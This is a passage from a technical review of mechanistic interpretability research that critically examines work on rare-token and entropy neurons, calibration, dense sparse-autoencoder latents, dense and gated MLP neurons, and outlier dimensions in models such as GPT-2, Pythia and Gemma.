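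Rare tokens also tend to have low predicted probabilities, which makes their loss more sensitive to any intervention. Lowering the correct token's logit by 1 raises the loss by 0.16 nats if the token had a probability of 90%, and by 0.99 if it had 1%. This would move the whole curve up without changing its shape if it affected all neurons equally, but it should affect entropy neurons especially, because shrinking all the logits changes the loss most when the correct token's logit is far below the highest ones. Entropy neurons could therefore stand out on rare tokens without being specialized for them. They probably can't account for the whole plateau, which contains dozens of neurons, but Liu and colleagues don't check how many of those are entropy or token-frequency neurons, even though they take their ablation method from Stolfo and colleagues.

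### How well do rare-token neurons work together?

Both papers argue that rare-token neurons form a coordinated group. The evidence is mixed. In the main text of *Emergent Specialization*, Liu and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 between the activations of neurons in the same group, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. In the appendix, the average correlations are far lower:

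| Model | Boosting neurons | Suppressing neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.036 | 0.016 | −0.007 |

The two measures can disagree because correlation subtracts each neuron's average activation first and cosine similarity doesn't. If two neurons fluctuate independently around 5, their cosine similarity is close to 1 and their correlation is close to 0. The high cosine similarities may therefore only reflect average activations far from zero. Correlation is the better test of whether neurons fire together, and in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large the correlations are about as low as for random neurons.

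These statistics don't separate boosting neurons from suppressing neurons either. In Pythia-410M, the average correlation between a boosting and a suppressing neuron is 0.040, slightly higher than between two boosting neurons.

*Distributed Specialization* gets a somewhat stronger result from principal component analysis, which measures how many independent directions a group's activations vary along. To explain 95% of the variance, groups of rare-token neurons need 72% to 81% as many components as they have neurons, compared with 82% to 90% for random groups. This suggests that rare-token neurons share some activity, but they are still far from acting as a unit.

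The same paper claims that the neurons are "spatially distributed" instead of clustered. A neuron's position within an MLP layer has no meaning, because reordering the neurons doesn't change what the layer computes. Liu and colleagues actually measure whether the neurons divide into subgroups whose activations share information. In all five models, their clustering score is higher for rare-token neurons (0.27 to 0.39) than for random ones (0.15 to 0.19). They dismiss the difference because it is statistically significant in only one model, but its consistency across models is still weak evidence for clustering. The text and the table also attribute some of the same scores to different models.

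They also tested whether particular attention heads supply these neurons with information about rare tokens. Removing a single influential head affected the neurons no more than removing a random one, but removing all the heads in a layer reduced the neurons' activations by 45% to 50%. This is evidence against a single dedicated head, though a small group of heads that can compensate for one another could still supply the information.

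The papers give reasonable evidence that a small share of final-layer neurons has an outsized effect on the loss for rare tokens. They give much weaker evidence that these neurons are specialized for rare tokens or work as a coordinated group.

### Could these units be parts of one mechanism?

| | Token-frequency neurons | Last-layer outlier dimensions | Rare-token neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of unit | MLP neuron | Residual-stream dimension | MLP neuron |
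| Selected by | Share of the ablation effect along the frequency direction | Median value in the layer's top 1% | Size of the loss change on rare tokens |
| Models | GPT-2 Small, Pythia 410M and 1B | Eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | GPT-2 and Pythia, up to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Favors | Common or rare tokens, depending on the neuron | Common tokens, in five of the eight models | Rare tokens if boosting, others if suppressing |

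None of these papers tests whether the units are part of the same mechanism. Macocco and colleagues say that their outlier dimensions and the token-frequency neurons might be different aspects of one mechanism, but leave the question to future work.

A final-layer neuron can affect the logits only through the dimensions of the residual stream. Its push along the frequency direction is a sum over those dimensions, and the outlier dimensions could plausibly supply most of it. The outliers would then provide a constant preference for common tokens, which neurons such as 23.417 would strengthen or weaken from one token to the next. But the outlier results for Pythia come from the 12-billion-parameter model, and the neuron results come from models of 1 billion parameters or fewer, which may not have the same outliers.

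One could test the connection in a single model by mean-ablating its token-frequency neurons while holding the outlier dimensions at their original values. If the neurons work through the outlier dimensions, the ablation should barely change the distance to the frequency distribution. For rare-token neurons, one could start by looking up where neuron 23.417 and the strongest entropy neurons fall in the ranking for Pythia 410M.

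An effect on common words isn't enough to identify the mechanism behind it. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, studied the average direction of the residual stream in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Removing this direction halfway through the network raised the loss by 0.88 nats at function words such as "the" and by 0.36 nats at content words, although he tested only 16 sentences. The direction overlaps only partly with the last layer's outlier dimensions, and Tuomi finds that its main role is to keep most MLP neurons switched off by default. Disrupting that role can evidently also make common words harder to predict.

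## Do these neurons keep a model calibrated?

Stolfo and colleagues argue that entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons help calibrate language models. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so tokens it gives an 80% chance should be correct about 80% of the time. Both kinds of neuron can make a model less confident, but this improves calibration only where the model would otherwise be overconfident. Most of the relevant experiments measure confidence without measuring calibration.

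### Entropy, calibration and stated confidence

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by the probability of the top token, then compare the average probability in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of predictions in the bin that were correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average probability.

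Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them the top token has a probability of 90%, and 48 of these (80%) are correct. In the other 40 the top token has a probability of 50%, and 20 are correct. The model is overconfident by 10 percentage points in the first group and calibrated in the second, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

If a neuron lowers the top probability by 10 points on every token, it corrects the first group but makes the second underconfident, and the ECE falls only to 0.04. If the neuron is active only in the first group, the ECE falls to zero. To calibrate a model well, a neuron that lowers the top probability therefore has to be active on the tokens where the model is overconfident and inactive on the others.

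Calibration differs from entropy, which doesn't depend on whether a prediction is right. A model that ignored the context and always predicted the overall token frequencies would have high entropy and almost perfect calibration but be nearly useless. Entropy can also be high when a model would answer a question correctly but could start its reply in many ways.

The confidence that a model states in words may not match the probability it gave to its answer. If a model writes that it is 90% sure, "90" is itself a token it has predicted. The experiments below deal only with next-token probabilities and the answers that come from them.

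### Losses on right and wrong predictions

Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 11.2378, one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. They clipped its activation by lowering any value above its mean to the mean, and compared the loss on each token with and without clipping.

The neuron slightly raised the loss on tokens that the model predicted correctly, but greatly reduced it on some tokens where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage of web text, the model wrongly predicted with high confidence that "Mes" would continue as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activity limited the rise in loss. The researchers call this hedging, and they found the same pattern for the strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B.

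Because the loss is logarithmic, anything that flattens a confident prediction will raise the loss slightly when the prediction is right and lower it much more when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and a neuron lowers the probability of the top token from 99% to 95%. If the top token is correct, the loss rises by $\ln(0.99/0.95) \approx 0.04$ nats. If it is wrong, the loss falls by $\ln(0.05/0.01) \approx 1.61$ nats. The neuron reduces the average loss only if the model is right less than about 97.5% of the time in such cases. If the model is right more often than that, the neuron raises the average loss, even though a plot of individual tokens would still show small increases and large decreases.

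The average loss is therefore more informative than the pattern. Baroni and colleagues measured it for the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. Mean-ablating any one of the three raised the average loss, so these neurons help the model on balance, but the benefit is small. Ablating all three together lowered entropy by just over 3% but changed the loss by about 0.1%, or roughly 0.003 nats per token.

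### Confidence in repeated text

A larger effect on entropy appears when a text repeats itself. Many language models have *induction heads*, attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Mr. Smith" appears early in a text and "Mr." appears again later, an induction head at the second "Mr." attends to "Smith", the token that followed the first "Mr.", and raises the logit for "Smith". Repetition is common in ordinary text and often lets a model predict the next token with very high confidence.

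Stolfo and colleagues studied this by giving GPT-2 Small sequences of 200 tokens, each made of 100 tokens of web text followed by an exact copy. (They used 100 such sequences according to the main text and 500 according to the appendix.) The model's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

During the second copy, they then clipped each neuron's activation to its average from the first copy. Clipping neuron 11.2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. Because entropy is already low in the second copy, a 70% reduction may be small in absolute terms. Clipping two of the other neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised the entropy, so not every entropy neuron makes the model less confident in this setting.

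The second copy is always exact, so a model that copies is right every time, and lowering its confidence probably does more harm than good. In ordinary text, a repeated phrase can end differently the second time, so lower confidence could be useful.

The researchers therefore repeated the test on 1,000 passages from the same web corpus, each containing a run of six tokens that occurs twice. Neuron 11.2378 still had the largest effect, but clipping it now reduced the entropy by at most 20%.

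Another neuron, 11.2870, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition, and it also raises the entropy. This timing makes sense, because the second "Mr." might introduce someone other than Smith, whereas a sequence that has already matched for 50 tokens will probably continue to match. A neuron that lowers confidence mainly where copying is riskier comes closer to calibrating the model than one that flattens every prediction equally. But Stolfo and colleagues didn't test whether this neuron made the model's probabilities more accurate at those positions.

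In Pythia 410M, four of the six token-frequency neurons the researchers examined became substantially more active in the second copy. One of them, neuron 23.417, makes the model more confident there. Clipping it tended to raise the loss on tokens the model had found easy and lower it on tokens the model had found hard, the reverse of the hedging pattern.

### How induction heads affect entropy neurons

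Stolfo and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the change in activation by switching off the three strongest ones in GPT-2 Small. They forced these heads to attend only to the first token of the text, where attention heads often attend when they are inactive.

Switching off the strongest head, which is in layer 5, lowered neuron 11.2378's average activation in the second copy from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the other two alone had little effect, but switching off all three brought its activation close to its level in the first copy. Switching off heads in the same layers that also attend mostly to the first token, but don't perform induction, made little difference.

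An induction head's output could carry a general signal that the text is repeating, or it could carry information about the particular token to copy. To separate these, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over the second copies, which keeps what is common to all repetitions and removes the details of each token. Replacing the strongest head's output this way lowered the neuron's activation only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron depends mostly on the general signal of repetition.

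This signal isn't enough to activate the neuron, though. Adding the same average outputs during the first copy, where nothing was repeating, had little effect. The induction heads also seem to affect the entropy neurons mostly indirectly. For five of the six neurons, the change in activation came directly from later blocks, especially the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in the last layer. The researchers suggest that these blocks combine the induction signal with other evidence that tokens are repeating, but leave this question for later work.

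### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Disabling entropy neurons and measuring the calibration error would test their role more directly. Baroni and colleagues came close to doing this with versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, in which entropy neurons have almost no effect. They made these models by replacing the denominator in each normalization step with a constant, one step at a time, while fine-tuning on web text.

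These models were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the expected calibration error (ECE) reportedly rose from 0.0019 to 0.034. The 0.0019 is probably a misprint for 0.019, because the paper gives its 95% confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020. If so, the error nearly doubled rather than rising eighteenfold.

Fine-tuning may account for part of the increase. Removing GPT-2 Medium's normalization took 500 training steps, or about 260 million tokens. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned another copy for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place. Ablating the entropy neurons had a weaker effect in this control than in the original model, so fine-tuning changed their role even with normalization intact. But the paper doesn't give the control's calibration error, so we can't tell how much of the increase in GPT-2 Medium came from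 fine-tuning alone.

For GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, Baroni and colleagues report all three versions:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuning alone made GPT-2 XL more confident but didn't change its calibration error. The version without LayerNorm was less confident than this fine-tuned control but worse calibrated. Entropy is therefore a poor substitute for calibration error, even within one family of models. The control also suggests that fine-tuning doesn't explain the rise in GPT-2 XL's calibration error, but that rise is only 0.003, compared with 0.015 in GPT-2 Medium (if the original figure was 0.019).

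Even if removing LayerNorm causes an increase, disabling entropy neurons may not be the cause. The researchers removed normalization from every layer, so the attention and MLP blocks received inputs that varied more in size. They suggest this may have made those blocks worse at representing uncertainty.

Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium reduced its entropy by a little over 3%, while removing LayerNorm reduced it by about 12%. Those three neurons would explain only about a quarter of the drop, although weaker entropy neurons could contribute too. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control brought its average entropy to the same level as that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, or 2%. Baroni and colleagues conclude that losing these neurons is only part of the explanation.

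The researchers say that ablating the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL had the opposite effect on confidence from the smaller models. But they describe this effect as an increase in confidence, which is also what they found in GPT-2 Medium. If the effect was reversed, these neurons had been making GPT-2 XL more confident, and ablating them wouldn't make it overconfident.

LayerNorm can also prevent extreme confidence independently of entropy neurons. On an unfiltered dataset, the version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 nats, compared with 2.4 for the original, although its median loss was only slightly higher. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the difference in averages. They contained characters or character combinations missing from the fine-tuning text, and the loss on some individual tokens exceeded a million nats. Normalization limits how large the logits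 can become by fixing the size of the final vector, so without it an unfamiliar input can produce enormous logits.

### Base and post-trained models

Earlier work found that models trained to follow instructions tend to be more overconfident than the base models they come from. Du and colleagues concluded that entropy neurons don't explain this difference, because the base and post-trained versions share most of them. They selected the neurons in each model by taking the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest output weights and choosing the ten with the lowest logit variance.

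In each of five model pairs from the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families, 8 to 10 of the ten neurons were the same before and after post-training. The shared neurons also had almost the same combination of weight norm and logit variance, with average differences of 2% or less.

This comparison uses only weights, so it can't rule out a change in how the neurons behave. Baroni and colleagues found the same leading entropy neurons in GPT-2 before and after removing LayerNorm, even though the neurons no longer worked afterward. A better test would be to ablate the shared neurons in both versions of a model and compare the change in calibration error.

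If these post-trained models are overconfident, as earlier work would suggest, the overlap supports the narrower conclusion that having entropy neurons isn't enough to keep a model calibrated.

### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

If entropy neurons restrain copying, disabling them might make a model more likely to repeat a false statement from its prompt. Tighidet and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can continue with the answer from the prompt ("Italy"), the answer it learned in training ("France") or something else. The researchers chose false answers to which each model assigned a very low probability, and always took the model's most probable continuation.

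They mean-ablated the entropy neurons in five models and recorded how often the source of the answer changed. For comparison, they ablated 100 random sets of the same number of other neurons. The table's percentile shows where the entropy neurons rank among these random sets. The last two columns give the share of each answer type that switched to the context, with the random-set average in brackets.

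| Model | Answers that changed source | Percentile | From neither to context | From stored knowledge to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

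Ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of at most 1% of answers. Most random sets of neurons had a smaller effect, but in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B several had an effect at least as large.

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. Their results support this for answers that originally matched neither the context nor the model's stored knowledge. In every model except Mistral-7B, ablating entropy neurons switched these answers to the context more often than ablating random neurons did. There is much less evidence that entropy neurons protect stored knowledge from being overridden. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, ablating them switched answers from stored knowledge to the context *less* often than ablating random neurons did.

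The experiment may understate the neurons' influence. It registers a change only when a different answer becomes the most probable, which entropy neurons rarely cause. The researchers also calculated the replacement values from the same prompts, all of which contain a repetition, so ablation kept whatever average increase in activation the repetition had caused. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by resetting neurons to their average activation from before the repetition began.

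More extreme interventions gave very different results. Setting Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons to about three standard deviations above their means changed the source of 99.5% of its answers, compared with 1.0% in Phi-1.5. Shrinking all the logits uniformly couldn't have done this, so at such high activations the neurons in Llama-3-8B must also have affected some logits more than others. The result is therefore weak evidence about their ordinary role in controlling confidence.

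### From hedging to calibration

There is good evidence that some entropy neurons reduce a model's confidence, especially in repeated text, and that they slightly reduce average loss in GPT-2 Medium. It is uncertain whether they calibrate the model, because none of these papers reports calibration error after ablating only the entropy neurons. The closest evidence comes from removing LayerNorm, which also changes many other things in the model.

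One could test this directly by ablating the neurons in an otherwise unchanged model and measuring the ECE. One could then divide all the model's logits by a single constant, chosen on separate text to minimize the ECE. If this restored the original calibration, the neurons would have been lowering the model's confidence in general, which a fixed temperature could do instead. If it didn't, that would be evidence that they adjust confidence to the context, as the timing of neuron 11.2870 suggests.

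## Are units that fire almost all the time meaningful?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are supposed to use only a few latents per token, so a latent active on a large share of tokens looks like a failure of training. For example, if an SAE has 16,384 latents and uses 100 per token on average, the average latent is active on about 0.6% of tokens. A latent active on 30% of tokens fires about 50 times as often.

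Dense latents are also hard to describe. A few examples make a latent's meaning clear if it fires only in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. But when a latent fires on half of all tokens in every kind of text, the examples usually have nothing obvious in common.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that dense latents reflect real properties of the language model. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, a much lower cutoff than the nearly 100% used for dense neurons. Most of their analysis covers Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used SAEs with about 16,000 latents from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection that covers every layer of the model. These SAEs use the JumpReLU function, which leaves a latent's value unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below.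 For some experiments, they trained their own TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active latents.

### Pairs of opposite latents

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite weights. In these SAEs a latent's value can't be negative, so one latent can't represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Suppose the residual stream varies between −3 and 3 along a direction $v$. One latent can write $v$ when the value is positive, and another can write $-v$ when it is negative. If both signs are equally common, each latent may be active on up to half of all tokens, although together they represent a single number.

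To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $e$ is a latent's encoder (input) weight vector and $d$ its decoder (output) vector. If two latents have exactly opposite weights, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but in practice scores near 1 came only from opposite pairs. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Dense latents also had high scores in TopK SAEs and GPT-2.

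High density is less suspicious when latents come in pairs that cover opposite sides of a quantity centered on zero. Each latent should then be active about half the time, and its description may make sense only together with its partner's. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a two-sided version of JumpReLU for anticorrelated features. This could let one latent represent both sides, but it would be active about twice as often as either latent in a pair.

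### Removing the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues then tested whether dense latents come from the SAE's training or from the language model's activations. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the last layer, using 1 billion tokens of web text. They took the subspace spanned by its dense latents and removed it from every activation vector:

$$x' = x - Px$$

where $P$ projects a vector onto that subspace. Finally, they trained a new SAE on the vectors $x'$. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents and trained another SAE on the result. They did all this with 16,384 and with 32,768 latents.

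At both sizes, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the original or the control. In all of these SAEs, the number of dense latents settled within about the first 100,000 steps, and longer training didn't remove them.

If SAE training produced dense latents from any input, new ones should have appeared after the removal. The result is therefore good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the model's activations. It doesn't establish that the model uses those directions or that they have a clear meaning, because the experiment doesn't measure the model's output.

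The control also doesn't rule out that training might produce dense latents wherever variance is high, whatever the directions represent. SAE training penalizes squared error, and reconstructing the directions along which activations vary most reduces that error most. This could explain the result if the dense subspace has much more variance than the control subspace. A better control would remove other directions with the same total variance. There is some evidence against this explanation. Only one antipodal pair lies close to the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, and the other dense latents have little of their length in the top five components. But the retraining experiment covers only the last layer, where dense latents differ from those elsewhere in the model.

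### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes with automated tests:

| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | The topic under discussion, which differs between texts | Steering changes the topic in the intended direction in over 75% of the cases where it changes |
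| Nullspace | Directions that the unembedding nearly ignores | More than 0.2 of the encoder weight lies in the 10 directions with the smallest singular values |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens they most promote or suppress share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word class predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
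| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Only the context-binding and nullspace classes have support from experiments that changed the model's activations. The other tests use correlations or weights, so they don't establish that the model relies on these latents.

The nullspace latents make up about 40% of the dense latents in the last layer. Sun and colleagues suspected that some of them carry the signal that entropy neurons write. They held the residual stream constant along each latent's direction and measured the change in the output's entropy over 10,000 tokens. Some directions had much larger effects than those of 50 random latents, and latent 14325 had the largest. Ablating its direction lowered the entropy, so that direction normally makes the model less confident. The effect shrank substantially when they froze the denominator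 in the final normalization, as it does for entropy neurons. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so knowing that a latent writes to the null space isn't enough to identify its function.

Sun and colleagues tested whether a pair of context-binding latents could change what the model writes about. One pair, latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12, seemed to track facts about casinos and the search for a buyer, respectively, in one text, and healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers gave the model at least 400 tokens of a text, removed the pair's directions and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength. A second language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to the passages where the first latent had been active or to those where the second had.

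Steering several of these pairs reliably changed the topic in the intended direction. The judge could decide much less often when it compared the continuations with passages from other texts. For latents 7541 and 2009, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 4% to 71%. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair marks which of a text's ideas is currently active and has no fixed topic. But they acknowledge that it could instead represent an abstract property that is hard to name. For example, a pair that separated a text's main subject from its side details would also pick out different topics in different texts.

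The classes appear at different depths. Latents that track sentences, paragraphs and word class are most common in early layers, and context-binding latents are most common in the middle. Alphabet latents are dense only in the final layer. The subspace that dense latents span is similar across layers 0 to 4, settles into a different one across layers 10 to 22, and changes again in the last few layers. The number of dense latents is stable through the middle of the network and rises in the last two layers. This progression is expected if dense latents follow the model's computation from processing the text to predicting the next token.

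Even so, Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of several sparse features. They classified latents from one SAE per layer, so SAEs with other sizes or sparsity settings could give a different list.

### Is density a product of the sparsity penalty?

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why the usual sparsity penalty allows dense latents. (Rajamanoharan also coauthored the paper by Sun and colleagues.) The penalty is proportional to the average number of active latents per token, known as L0. If latent $i$ is active on a share $f_i$ of tokens, this average is $\sum_i f_i$. One latent active on 50% of tokens therefore adds as much to the penalty as 50 latents each active on 1%. Training will keep the dense latent if it reduces reconstruction error more than the 50 others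 would. A similar argument applies to TopK SAEs.

They added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, which makes the penalty proportional to

$$\sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

With $f_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is $0.5 \times 6 = 3$ for the latent that is active on 50% of tokens and $50 \times 0.01 \times 1.1 = 0.55$ for the 50 rare latents together. The dense latent's penalty is now more than five times the combined penalty of the rare ones.

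Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A new penalty removed most dense latents, barely changed the rest of the frequency distribution, and only slightly worsened reconstruction at a given L0.

They also measured how well a language model could describe each latent and then use the description to predict its activations. The new SAEs showed no clear benefit when all latents counted equally in the average score. When they weighted each latent by how often it fired, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones, because dense latents that are hard to describe count for more in this average. In all the SAEs they tested, latents that fired more often tended to be harder to interpret.

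The researchers were unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement, because it might only split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that describes the method, objected that dense latents might be basis directions for subspaces that the model uses all the time. If so, splitting them could raise interpretability scores while making the SAE a less faithful description of the model.

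These results are compatible with the subspace-removal experiment. The language model's activations can contain a subspace that carries information on most tokens, while the SAE's training determines how many latents share that subspace and how often each one fires. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the paper by Sun and colleagues, reports that SAEs with different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it.

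Other work also suggests that the training setup shapes individual latents. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that SAEs trained with the wrong L0 learn incorrect features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a case study in which an ordinary SAE assigned 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's later computation assigned only two. The evidence that a dense subspace is real is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular dense latent is. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that because dense latents are so often active together, the SAE can reconstruct the subspace as well from mixtures of the features the model uses as from the features themselves. For example, some of their latents seem to mix position in the sentence with position in the paragraph.

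### Dense neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia

The MLP neurons of GPT-2 and Pythia are trained without a sparsity penalty, so dense neurons need a different explanation. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's activation frequency with the cosine similarity between its input and output weights. In GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, almost all neurons that fired very often had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. They found this relationship unexpectedly strong and said they didn't fully understand it.

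The weights do suggest what such a neuron does to the residual stream. Ignoring normalization, suppose a neuron reads the stream along a direction $u$ of length 1, has an input bias $b$, and writes $-cu$. If its input is well above zero, GELU hardly changes it, so the activation is about $s + b$, where $s = u\cdot x$. After the neuron has written its output, the stream's component along $u$ is

$$s - c(s+b) = (1-c)\,s - cb$$

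With $c = 0.3$ and $b = 3$, the neuron changes values of 0, 2 and 4 to −0.9, 0.5 and 1.9, subtracting a constant and shrinking the differences between tokens by 30%. OPT's "weather" neuron also removes something from the stream, but only when a particular word appears. A dense neuron with opposed weights removes something on nearly every token, so there may be no meaningful condition that explains when it fires.

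Real neurons do this less cleanly. The cosine similarities that Gurnee and colleagues measured never fell much below −0.8. At −0.8, the part of the output vector perpendicular to the input direction is still 60% as long as the whole vector, so the neuron also adds something new to the stream.

Unlike neurons with a clear meaning, the dense neurons rarely had close counterparts in models trained from other random weights. This could be because neurons that are always on together act almost like a single linear map. Many sets of neurons can produce the same map, so two models could shrink the same directions without having matching neurons. Gurnee and colleagues didn't test this, but one could compare the combined maps of several models' dense neurons to see whether the maps are more alike than the individual neurons.

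Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured the effect of opposed weights more directly. They removed the previous layer's output from an MLP's input and recorded how much the MLP's output changed along the direction of that output. In Pythia-160M, the MLP counteracted 36% of the previous layer's output, averaged over layers from about one-eighth to five-eighths of the way through the network. This effect, which they call damping, came from active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights in Pythia-160M, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium.

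This supports the explanation above, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan didn't sort neurons by how often they fire, so we can't tell from their results how much of the damping comes from dense neurons rather than from neurons that fire only occasionally. Damping also doesn't always shrink the signal overall. In the two GPT-2 models, attention and the MLP added more along the previous layer's direction than the damping removed.

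### Gated neurons that act when their gates are closed

Newer, gated models have a different pattern of weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* compares neurons' input and output weights in 12 such models. In all of them, the median cosine similarity between them is positive in the early-middle layers and negative near the end, whereas GPT-2's opposed neurons are mostly in the early layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, and more than 80% of these reinforce that direction when their gate is open.

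Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the MLPs in these layers damped what they read in all ten of their main gated models. Most or all of the damping came from neurons with aligned weights whose gates were closed. SiLU and GELU are slightly negative for negative inputs, so a closed gate lets through a small signal with the opposite sign. For example, SiLU turns a gate input of −1 into about −0.27. If the neuron's other factor is 2, its activation is about −0.54, and it subtracts some of the direction it read. With the gate open, the same neuron would add to that direction.

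Each closed neuron subtracts little, but 62% to 83% of gates were closed at any token. Together, the MLP's neurons counteracted 15% to 46% of an average direction. So in gated models, neurons that seem inactive on most tokens can do what dense neurons appear to do in GPT-2. Counting open gates would make such a neuron look rarely active, even though it affects the residual stream almost all the time.

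Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether closed gates cause the damping by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on a further 249 million tokens while gradually reducing the negative part of SiLU to zero. Damping of the previous layer's output fell from 0.336 to −0.002, compared with 0.320 in a control with ordinary SiLU. The modified model's loss was 0.165 nats higher than the control's, which could mean that damping is useful or that the model hadn't fully adapted to losing it. Small models trained from scratch without the negative part did no worse than ordinary ones, but they had only about 51 million parameters.

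The damping doesn't seem specific to particular information. In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the previous layer's output slightly less than it damped that layer's output from another token. This is evidence against the idea that each layer mainly removes mistaken features added by the one before. It suggests that a unit can have a consistent effect on the residual stream without representing anything one could name. But the averages may hide exceptions, since MLPs amplified some directions and strongly damped others.

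Some always-active neurons may be essential to a model. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) reports that many open-weight transformers have neurons that stay highly active across different kinds of tasks, and that removing a tiny subset of them makes the model's behavior collapse. Those neurons stand out for how strongly they activate, so they may not be the ones that activate most often. Mean ablation would help show whether the model needs the variation in these neurons' activations or only their average.

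## What are outlier dimensions and massive activations, and how do they form?

The residual stream contains two kinds of extreme values, and papers often use the same names for both. An outlier dimension has unusually large values on many tokens. A massive activation is a single enormous value in one dimension on a particular token, where that dimension has ordinary values on most other tokens.

Suppose that in a text of 4,096 tokens, dimension A has values between 7 and 10 on every token, while dimension B has a value of 2,500 on the first token and about 0.2 on all the others. The median absolute value is about 8 for A and 0.2 for B, so a test based on the median detects only A. A test based on the average would also miss B, whose average is only about 0.8, but a test based on the maximum would detect it. Macocco and colleagues used the median to select the last-layer outlier dimensions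 that favor common tokens, so those dimensions resemble A.

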